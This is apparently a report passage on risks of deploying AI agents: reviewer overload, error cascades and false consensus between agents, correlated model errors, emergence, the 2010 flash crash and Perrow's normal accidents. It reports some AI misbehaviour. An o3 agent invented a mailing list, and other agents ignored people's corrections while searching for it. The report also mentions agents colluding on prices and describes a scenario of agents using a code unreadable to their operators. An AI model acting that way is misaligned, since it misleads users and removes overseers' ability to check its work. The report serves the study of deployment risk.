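When the number of decisions rises sixfold to 600 a day and one reviewer checks a random 100, the number of missed errors rises 51-fold. If the reviewer skims everything instead, an eight-hour day leaves 48 seconds for each decision, down from 4.8 minutes. Skimming still catches more errors than checking a random 100, as long as it catches more than 15 percent of them. But it also puts a human approval on all 600 decisions, so the change doesn't show in the records. If the reviewer checked only 100 and the insurer held back the rest,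 the queue would grow by 500 a day.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that constant requests for approval can lead to fatigue and "superficial consent". They recommend concentrating human checks on actions that are uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people. Like checking the riskiest 100, this only works if someone can tell which decisions are risky. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents, mostly research papers about agents. Forty clearly showed how agents get access to tools, but only six showed where the checkpoints were.

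More accurate agents would help but would also make reviewing harder. At an error rate of 0.2 percent, the agents make 1.2 errors a day, and a reviewer who checks 100 random decisions a day comes across an error about once every five working days. Reviewers find it hard to stay alert for something so rare. If the insurer responds to the better accuracy by giving the agents ten times as many claims, they will again make 12 errors a day, and the reviewer will be out of practice at spotting them.

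### A company that doubled its programmers' output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers started using AI in different months, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month.

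Between early 2025 and April 2026, active developers' average number of pull requests per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3. He et al. link an increase of about 46 percent to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the rise affected all developers at once, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests the company had before, about 11 of them without human review, it would now have 310, about 99 of them without human review.

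Reviewers did as much careful work as before. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. As a result, the share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that take longer to appear and code that has become harder to maintain. So far, the company fits the early part of Woods and Dekker's sequence, with higher demands and thinner review, but the study did not find the failure that is supposed to follow.

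*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and also finds less human review where there are more signs of automation. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of pull requests with a human review fell below 30 percent. That share was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so agents cannot be the only cause of the difference between this group and others. The typical gap in human review between AI-written and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor.

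### Much more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the extra work into later stages, studying more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately.

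With autocomplete and agents combined, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes) but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. The table shows the separate effects of autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and of agents that work alongside the developer.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
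| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose the previous stage's output grows by a factor of A and people put in the same effort as before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the next stage grows by a factor of

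(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

If A is 2, the result is about 1.43. As A grows without limit, the result approaches 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59 percent. With agents, the number of files changed rose by 187 percent, which exceeds this limit because agents also do some of the work at later stages.

The model fits well, but Demirer and colleagues did not observe how long people spent on review, so the human bottleneck is an inference. They also found more new apps in app stores but no increase in total app use. The extra apps may have been of poor quality, or people may not have found them yet.

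### Where the two studies disagree

Output per developer doubled in one study, while releases rose by only 30 percent in the other. Much of this difference comes from what the researchers counted. The study by He and colleagues measured pull requests, which come in the middle of the process. Its estimate of a 46 percent increase from developers' own use of AI is lower than the 65 percent increase in pull requests that Demirer and colleagues found for agents.

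The studies disagree more clearly about why the gains grew over time. In the study by He and colleagues, output rose as developers gained experience with AI, and AI users did not clearly gain more than non-users after any of three new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found that early users of Claude Code gained much more after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and they attribute this mostly to better models. The result about model releases from He and colleagues is weak evidence against this explanation, because only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI after the last release. Their method also can't detect an improvement that reached everyone in the same month.

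The answer matters to a firm planning how many reviewers it needs. The firm can track its developers' use of AI in its logs, but it doesn't control when another company releases a better model.

### What a firm could predict

The doubled review load was predictable from arithmetic. If every engineer produces twice as many pull requests and the same proportion of engineers review them, each reviewer gets twice as many. The general pattern was also familiar long before coding agents existed. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) looked back on three decades of Bainbridge's ironies.

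How people will cope with the load is much harder to predict. Woods warns that forecasts of how a technology will change work "can be and are often quite wrong". The company's reviewers could have refused the extra work, let the queue grow or sent more changes back. A manager who asks staff how they work may hear only the official procedure. If the manager watched the grocery chain's buyers for a morning, they might discover that one approves every order under $500 without reading it and another phones the supplier about any unusually large order.

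Woods and Dekker's sequence is also easy to apply after the fact. Allspaw remarks that once people see the pattern, they will recognise it in unexpected places. That may mean it is common, but a pattern that fits almost any accident doesn't help a firm predict the next one. The firm could make the idea testable by choosing a measure before launch, such as the share of reviews with a comment, and predicting how far it will fall and what will go wrong if it does.

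### When workarounds make a deployment safer

People's adaptations also prevent failures. Allspaw argues that developers' informal rules "are often the only things keeping the system working". The buyer who phones suppliers could have found that rice was plentiful before the chain's agent tripled its order. Nobody designed this safeguard, and a test of the agent alone would have made the deployment look more dangerous than it was.

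Such safeguards may disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. Suppose the agent places 12 bad orders a month and the buyer stops ten of them without telling anyone. The managers see only two, conclude that the agent is reliable and move the buyer to other work. The next month they see 12, although the agent hasn't changed.

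## Errors and false beliefs that spread between agents

If the grocery chain reassigns the buyer who stops bad orders, only other agents are left to stop those orders. Suppose the chain now runs four agents: one reads suppliers' messages, one forecasts sales, one places orders and one checks them. Although the agents share one goal, they can fail as a team in four ways. An agent may misread what another passes to it. An error may spread from agent to agent in a cascade. The agents may agree on a wrong answer (a false consensus). Or the facts and terms they all rely on may gradually become inaccurate.

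### Misread handoffs

A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company's chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes an accurate request to a booking agent, but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, as most travellers are. It therefore buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, even though neither agent wrote anything false about the trip.

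Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a form that has fixed fields. An empty field for the departure airport would stop the booking until the chatbot had asked the contractor. But a form doesn't reveal wrong information. If the chatbot enters Melbourne for a contractor who lives in Perth, the form looks complete. Forms can also cause failures. In *MASLab* (2025), more than half the failures of one system on two sets of test questions occurred because a fairly small model did not produce the required format. Stronger models would probably make fewer formatting errors.

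Meaning can also change gradually as agents pass work to one another. Huang and colleagues had an engineer agent interpret a technical report on a product, a designer agent turn that interpretation into an advertisement, and a product manager agent polish it. Only the engineer agent saw the report. GPT-5 then compared the advertisement with the report and scored the distortion from 1 (none) to 10 (invented claims). A score of 4 to 6 means that the advertisement dropped an important limit, for example by calling a watch "beach-ready" when it is waterproof only in pools, and a score of 7 or 8 means that it was severely inaccurate. The test covered five products with three runs each, and the average scores for the products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33.

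Of the 61 distortions in these advertisements, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and five were misrepresentations or inventions. The experiment doesn't show how many of these distortions the handoffs caused, because advertisements usually omit and exaggerate, and Huang and colleagues did not have a single agent write one directly from the report for comparison.

### What goes wrong in teams

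Misunderstandings between agents account for only some of the failures in teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected records of 1,642 runs from seven popular software frameworks for building teams of agents. Human experts developed the 14 failure modes mentioned earlier by reading some of the records and refining the definitions until they mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.88). A language model then labelled the full collection.

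About 44 percent of the failures concerned the system's design, such as when an agent repeated finished steps or did not stop at the right point. Another 32 percent were misalignment between agents, such as not requesting missing information, and 24 percent were faults in checking the result. A single agent can also repeat steps or check its work badly, so perhaps a third of the failures clearly come from interaction between agents. The percentages are shares of all failures and don't measure how often a team fails. They come from models of the GPT-4o generation, and newer models may fail in different proportions.

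*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study, but it covers only debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. It examined 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. Agents failed to correct an error in 94.9 percent of them, and 83.4 percent involved faulty agreement, such as settling on an answer too early. One debate can count toward several types of failure, so these figures are not comparable with those of Cemri and colleagues.

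The first figure is also high partly by definition, since a debate that ends wrong has usually failed to correct something. Comparing the failed debates with 500 successful ones is more informative. Reasoning errors were as common in the successful debates as in the failed ones, at 35 percent, but the agents stuck to a wrong reading of the question in 60 percent of the failed debates and 8 percent of the successful ones. A deployer who measures only how often each agent makes a mistake would therefore miss much of the difference between good teams and bad ones.

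### How one error becomes many

Suppose each faulty output reaches four other agents, and each of them accepts it with a probability of 0.2. The first error produces 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new errors on average, those produce 0.64 more, and so on. The average total, including the first error, is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

If the probability is 0.3, each error produces an average of 1.2 new ones, so the average number grows at every step until there are no more agents for the error to spread to. The threshold for growth is 0.25, where each error produces an average of one more.

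| Chance that an agent accepts the error | New errors per error | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | Grows until no agents are left |

The size of a cascade is hard to predict near the tipping point, because small differences in the probability that an agent accepts an error can change it greatly. If a deployer shows agents a false statement 100 times and they accept it 20 times, the true probability of acceptance plausibly lies between 0.13 and 0.29. An error would reach about two agents in total at the lower end of that range, but could spread through the whole system at the upper end.

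Even at 0.3, an error has about a 60 percent chance of dying out by itself, because the first few agents may happen to reject it. If a deployer tests three errors, all three would die out about one time in five, and the deployer might wrongly conclude that errors don't spread.

This calculation assumes that every faulty output reaches four agents that have not yet seen the error, that each accepts it independently with the same probability, and that nobody corrects it. In a real team, agents often hear from the same colleagues, so an error reaches fewer new agents but reaches some repeatedly. An agent that receives the same false claim from three colleagues, with a 0.2 chance of accepting it each time, has a 49 percent chance of accepting it at least once. In a one-way chain, each output reaches only one agent, so the number of new errors cannot grow from step to step. The error can still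 do damage. If each agent accepts it with probability 0.9, it has a 59 percent chance of surviving five handoffs.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, add the shape of the network and the chance of correction. In their model, a small error tends to grow if

β × ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the error from one other agent in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent then drops it. The spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network can amplify what passes through it. If every agent sends output to four others and receives output from four others, ρ(A) is 4. For a one-way chain, ρ(A) is 0, so the test does not flag an error that survives to the end of the chain.

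In six frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. The estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 depending on the network, while δ was never above 0.025, so the agents hardly ever corrected the error once they had adopted it. These values may overstate how easily ordinary mistakes spread and persist, because models learn to follow their instructions and may trust messages from other agents less. The model of the spread fit the data well, but the researchers had fitted it to the same data, which is easier than predicting the spread in a new team.

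Where an error started mattered as much as how it spread from agent to agent. In two frameworks where a supervisor exchanges messages with several workers, the infection rate was 100 percent when the error began with the supervisor, but 15.9 and 9.7 percent when it began with a worker. A designer could have predicted the direction of this difference from a diagram of who sends messages to whom. Reid and colleagues cite a similar result by Barrak for a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that team, a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

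### When extra votes add little

Firms may have several agents answer the same question so that the majority can outvote a mistake. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote cuts the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent. If the agents always make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10 percent and the extra agents only add cost. The middle column below covers the case where all the agents share one answer on a random half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

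| Agents voting | Wrong majority if errors are independent | If half the answers are shared | If all answers are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 10% |

With half the answers shared, no number of agents can bring the error rate below 5 percent. Pitre and colleagues found that increasing a team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures, although their agents debated rather than simply voting.

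Using different models should make errors more independent, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that it helps less than one might expect. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. (Reid and colleagues attach the 60 percent to the whole collection of over 350 models, but it applies only to the smaller group.)

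These figures show that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems. If two models are each right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and they choose randomly among three wrong options when they err, about 2.0 percent of their shared answers would be wrong. If they instead give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both are wrong, the share rises to 3.6 percent. It would be higher if both models also tended to fail on the same hard questions. The figures don't show how often two models are wrong at the same time, so a deployer can't use them to determine which column of the table applies.

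Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A deployer therefore cannot assume that models from different suppliers will make different errors, but it can test a particular pair on questions from its own work.

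Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got "wrong", sometimes with the same answer. Faulty keys could also help explain why better models seem to share more errors.

Shared errors also make an agent worse at checking other agents' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge the others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The grocery chain's checking agent could approve a bad order for the same reason.

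### Following the majority or the expert

Agents that start with different answers may still agree on a wrong one after reading one another's answers. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, groups whose initial majority was wrong reached the right answer only about a third of the time, while groups whose initial majority was right kept the right answer about nine times in ten. The group overruled a minority agent that was initially right in 13.5 percent of debates and adopted its answer in 5.8 percent.

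The debates still helped on balance. In 20.7 percent of them, the group moved from a wrong majority to a right answer, and in 3.6 percent it moved from a right majority to a wrong answer. On ethical questions, however, only 3.3 percent of the debates corrected a wrong majority, while 12.3 percent turned a right majority wrong. One possible reason is that ethical questions offer less evidence that a minority could use to show it is right.

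Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of social pressure. In one experiment, seven agents found a popular but false news story, and three found a little-read correction. A summarising agent heard both sides for five rounds and then judged the story. It wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs. With so few runs, the actual error rate could plausibly be between 26 and 88 percent. The majority always backed the false story, which also had more famous sources, so those sources could also explain the result.

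A second experiment avoided this problem by reversing the majority. Agents playing analysts wanted to fix an overheating phone by slowing its processor, while agents playing engineers had correctly traced the overheating to a software fault. When seven analysts opposed three engineers, a moderator that had initially favoured the engineers switched to the wrong remedy in all four runs. When seven engineers opposed three analysts, a moderator that had initially favoured the analysts switched to the right one in three of four runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that the moderator followed the majority more than the evidence.

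Deference to authority had an even clearer effect. Five agents worked in turn on a patient's treatment plan. The second gave the correct plan according to medical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a wrong one. The fourth checked for errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan. The final plan was wrong in all ten runs when the last two agents' instructions called the doctor highly experienced, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be mistaken. It was wrong in none of ten runs when the instructions did not present the doctor as an authority.

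The difference is too large to be chance, but all 20 runs used the same clinical information, so other cases might produce a smaller effect. A designer could easily have guessed that praising the doctor would give the doctor's plan more weight, but would have found it much harder to guess that a short description would raise the error rate from zero to 100 percent.

### An invention that became a fact

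AI Digest runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together using a group chat and shared files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* recounts that o3, an OpenAI model, invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". The four agents then searched for the list for four days, although several people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

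Reid and colleagues explain that agents that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Claude Opus tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox, and each agent spent more than eight hours on the search. The agents ran on models from different companies, so mixing models was not enough to prevent the error. The file and the agents' long-term memories also kept the false belief available after the original message had scrolled out of sight.

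The meaning of a shared term can drift even if no agent invents anything. For example, the grocery chain's agents might at first use "available" to mean rice in the warehouse. The ordering agent then includes rice on a lorry, because it will arrive tomorrow, and the forecasting agent adds rice that a supplier has promised for next week. After a month, the agents report 20 tonnes available when the warehouse holds five. Each change seemed reasonable and the agents' messages agree, so only a check against the warehouse's stock would reveal the problem.

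It seems plausible that false beliefs shared between agents get harder to correct with time, but there is little good evidence on how much harder. Xie and colleagues report that a correction at the second step of a task came after 1.0 "polluted rounds" on average, compared with 3.9 at the sixth step. This measure counts the faulty material produced before the correction, so it would rise with delay even if agents accepted every correction immediately. Reid and colleagues note that existing tests of conformity measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, not how firmly they hold it afterwards.

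### What a designer can know in advance

A designer can see several risk factors before any agent runs: where agents exchange free text, which of them share a model, and whether anyone compares the final result with the original request. Reid and colleagues link free text to misread handoffs, shared models to false consensus, and the lack of an overall check to cascades and drift. The designer can therefore predict the kinds of failure to expect and many of the conditions that lead to them.

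*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and states that predicting a team's most likely failure mode from its configuration alone "appears feasible". Its evidence includes three cases that were matched to Cemri and colleagues' categories after they had happened, and one of them fit no category well. Pitre and colleagues give a reason to doubt the claim. They found that changing the number of agents, their roles or their hierarchy made no detectable difference to how often the agents agreed too early or ignored corrections. Access to evidence mattered much more. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require combining several facts.

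A deployer can estimate how far errors spread by planting false statements in the assembled team of agents, as Xie and colleagues did. But the experiment with the senior doctor suggests that the result may apply only to similar statements from similar sources.

No one can list in advance the false statements that agents might pass on. Before the AI Village began, an observer could have predicted that a model would sometimes invent things and that other agents might believe them, but not that the agents would spend four days looking for 93 people who didn't exist. Developers can still design a safeguard without knowing what the error will be. A rule that every shared file must name its source would have exposed the empty mailing list, and it would work equally well for an invented invoice.

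Once a team of agents is running, some individual failures can be predicted shortly before they happen. Pitre and colleagues trained a program to warn that agents were about to agree too early, using only patterns such as disagreement, changed answers and stated confidence. One round ahead, it caught 69 percent of the debates where this happened, and 60 percent of its warnings were right. About 44 percent of the debates in that test ended in premature agreement. If only 10 percent of a firm's debates did, and the program had the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one warning in six would be right, and the people checking the warnings might soon stop taking them seriously.

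## What complex-systems analysis can predict about groups of agents

A group of agents can behave badly even if no agent makes a mistake. Researchers who study complex systems, such as markets, traffic and flocks of birds, try to explain how a group comes to do things its members don't do alone. Some of their methods need only a diagram and a few measurements, so a deployer can use them before running the agents together.

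### Emergence and simulation

Fromm's *Types and Forms of Emergence* calls a property emergent if a system has it but none of its basic parts does. For example, a pile of sand has a slope even though no single grain does, and the slope can be explained by where the grains lie.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a state of a system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, "but only by simulation". No formula gives the result directly, so finding it requires working through every step. This definition is more exact than "unforeseeable", which is what people often mean by "emergent".

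Bedau's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A "glider" of five cells returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so simple arithmetic gives its position after a million steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, throws out debris in all directions. Bedau wrote that, as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it. People who ran it found that it stops growing after 1,103 steps.

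Weak emergence is therefore compatible with prediction. Anyone who knows the rules and the starting pattern can run the game on a fast computer and get the answer early. *Setting the Demons Loose* makes the related argument that the lack of a computational shortcut does not guarantee unpredictability. AI agents are harder to simulate than the game's cells because nobody can write their rules in two lines, and their starting conditions may include the whole web.

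### Four types of feedback

Fromm sorts emergence by its feedback, meaning the ways in which the behaviour of the whole system acts back on its parts.

| Type | Feedback | Example | Predictability, according to Fromm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I, nominal** | None from the whole to the parts | The gears of a watch show the time | Predictable |
| **II, weak** | The parts form a whole that influences them in turn | Fish steer by the shoal they belong to | Predictable in principle, though not in every detail |
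| **III, multiple** | Several loops, some amplifying and some damping | Share prices rise in bubbles and collapse | Chaotic or not predictable |
| **IV, strong** | Loops between whole systems, which create new levels | Life and culture develop | Not predictable even in principle |

In December 2025, Paul Darius, Thomas Hoppe and Andrei Aleksandrov of Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute in Berlin, applied these types to AI agents in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*. They exclude Type IV because they know of no example among AI agents, and Type I because they limit it to fixed machinery and passive things such as water molecules. They seem to have excluded Type I too quickly, since Fromm includes domino effects in it, and an error can spread in much the same way when each agent passes it to the next without checking.

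Darius and colleagues' main scenario is an electricity network of the near future. Agents in people's homes buy and sell power from solar panels and batteries, other agents pool many homes into "virtual power plants", and others help run the national grid and trade across borders. They describe four patterns that could arise.

In herding, a favourable forecast leads some trading agents to buy. The price rises a little, so agents that follow trends buy too. The trade press then reports the rise, and agents that scan the news buy more. In tacit collusion, rival agents match each other's price rises. Darius and colleagues class both patterns as unstable Type II, since each step encourages the next. That label suits herding better than collusion, because in the pricing experiments with language models, prices settled above the competitive level and stayed there.

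The third pattern mixes trend-followers with agents that bet against trends and agents that fake a trend to profit from the followers. This is Type III, with bubbles of many sizes whose timing nobody can forecast. In the fourth, the grid's agents develop their own compressed code to coordinate. Human operators can't read it, so they don't notice when a fault or an attacker corrupts it, and the failure spreads until it causes a blackout. Darius and colleagues assembled this chain of events from separate studies and did not simulate it, so it shows how a blackout could happen but not how likely one is. They claim only that the type of feedback "indicates which form of effect to expect".

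### A market that 250 agents can upset

Fromm expects damping feedback to make a system stable and amplifying feedback to make it unstable. A deployer also needs to know how many agents there are, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a wholesale lettuce market sells out every day, so that each day's price depends only on that day's orders. The normal price is $20 a crate. Every buyer's agent looks at yesterday's price and orders a little less if it was high, or a little more if it was low. Each agent's reaction moves today's price to the other side of normal by 0.004 of yesterday's deviation. With n agents,

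today's deviation = −0.004 × n × yesterday's deviation

If the price starts $1 too high, it develops like this:

| Day | 200 agents | 300 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| 1 | −$0.80 | −$1.20 |
| 2 | +$0.64 | +$1.44 |
| 3 | −$0.51 | −$1.73 |
| 10 | +$0.11 | +$6.19 |

With 200 agents, each swing is 0.8 times the size of the last, and with 300 it is 1.2 times. The swings grow if there are more than 1/0.004, or 250, agents. The agents in the two markets are identical, and each behaves sensibly. A test of one agent would show it moving the price by less than half a cent, which looks harmless. But the same test would provide the figure of 0.004, and a tester could predict whether the swings will grow by multiplying it by the number of agents.

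All the feedback in this market is damping, yet the market is stable with 200 agents and unstable with 300. Fromm's rule correctly predicts stability with 200 agents but fails with 300. Darius and colleagues expect instability wherever feedback is purely damping or purely amplifying, which is wrong for the 200-agent market. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) is consistent with both results because it allows systems with either kind of feedback to be stable or unstable.

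### The flash crash of 2010

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulate American futures and share markets, investigated the crash together. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the two agencies' staffs released preliminary findings on May 18 and full findings on September 30, almost five months after the crash.

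Bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold.

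Fast automated traders were among the first buyers. They rarely hold contracts for long, so they soon began reselling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, and the program responded by selling faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, the price had fallen more than 5 percent in under five minutes, and offers to buy were down to less than 1 percent of the morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and then recovered.

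Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. According to CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders went to other venues, which may have had fewer buyers, and less than two minutes later Accenture shares sold for one cent each. The official investigation did not consider such rerouting a dominant cause. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, puts the cost of the crash at about $1 trillion, but most of that was a fall in market value that soon reversed.

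The program used trading volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, but the fast traders added volume without absorbing much. In a simplified model where each contract the program sells changes hands m times within the next minute, those trades alone lead the program to sell another 0.09 × m contracts. If m is more than about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, so the program's own selling makes it sell faster and faster.

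Inspecting the fast traders one at a time would not have revealed the danger. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records of every E-mini trade and found that these traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. All the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit".

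This kind of event was foreseeable. Automated selling had contributed to the October 1987 crash. In 2008 the economists Jennifer Huang and Jiang Wang published a model in which a big enough sale overwhelms the intermediaries and causes a crash without any bad news. The exchange had installed its five-second pause to stop such cascades.

Some of the conditions were also knowable. The fund company could see that its program had no price limit, and within the previous twelve months it had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts. It could not see the intermediaries' combined holdings, because the records were confidential. No one could have predicted the day and minute of the crash. Even the official explanation was incomplete. In 2015 American authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders that he meant to cancel, and the 2010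 findings don't mention those orders.

### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are bound to have serious accidents however well people run them. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand in time.

Perrow blamed two features, complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Coupling is tight if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to step in. The table pairs Perrow's examples with invented agents.

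| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most factories; an agent that sorts invoices for staff to pay on Friday | Dams; an agent that pays each invoice on arrival |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities; research agents whose shared notes people read before using them | Nuclear plants; several firms' agents that order from one another within seconds |

Perrow argues that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling needs two kinds of control that an organisation can't combine. Complex interactions require people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled responses under central command. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact.

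Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied to Perrow with apparent counterexamples. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant, all of which had few serious accidents. On the carriers, crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported their own mistakes without fear of punishment. Command was strict in routine work, but in a crisis the decision passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. If that is right, an organisation can combine central control with decentralised decisions, which Perrow thought incompatible.

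Neither theory is easy to test, so it is hard to say which is right. A clean record is weak evidence against Perrow, who did not claim that accidents would be frequent. A plant with a 1 percent chance of disaster each year has a 67 percent chance of getting through 40 years without one. Critics such as the sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained that Perrow gave no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, so people can be tempted to call a system complex after it has failed. The Berkeley group's theory has a similar weakness if people stop calling an organisation highly reliable once it has an accident. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, which favours the Berkeley group, but Sagan found so many close calls that he sided largely with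 Perrow.

Perrow's argument is most worrying for agents from several firms that exchange free text and act on it immediately. But tight coupling between agents is often a design choice, whereas a reactor's comes largely from physics. The grocery chain could loosen the coupling by holding every unusually large order for an hour, or by keeping two weeks of rice in the warehouse. The five-second trading pause in 2010 also loosened coupling, but very briefly.

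The Berkeley group's remedies are harder to apply to agents. They depend on experienced people who know the system and have time to watch it, but companies with coding agents have tended to review less. An aircraft carrier's crew also has one commander, while the agents on an ordering platform belong to competitors. One advantage of agents over crews is that a firm can put copies of them through thousands of drills.

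### What a deployer can work out before launch

This kind of analysis is most precise when it predicts thresholds, such as the 250 agents in the lettuce market. The spread of errors also has a threshold, which depends on how many new errors each error produces.

The shape of the network also affects how easily a false report spreads. In a ring of 1,000 agents that each talk only to their two neighbours, the report needs 500 handoffs to reach the far side. If all the agents exchange messages with one hub, it needs only two. Fromm considers two common shapes especially prone to cascades: small-world networks, where a few long-distance links bring everyone close together, and scale-free networks, where a few members have very many links. News travels fast in both, and most members have few contacts, which makes them easy to sway. If agents change their view when a fifth of their contacts disagree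 with them, one contact is enough to convert an agent that has four, but an agent with 40 changes its view only when eight disagree. A deployer that knows which agents talk to each other can see all this from a diagram of the network.

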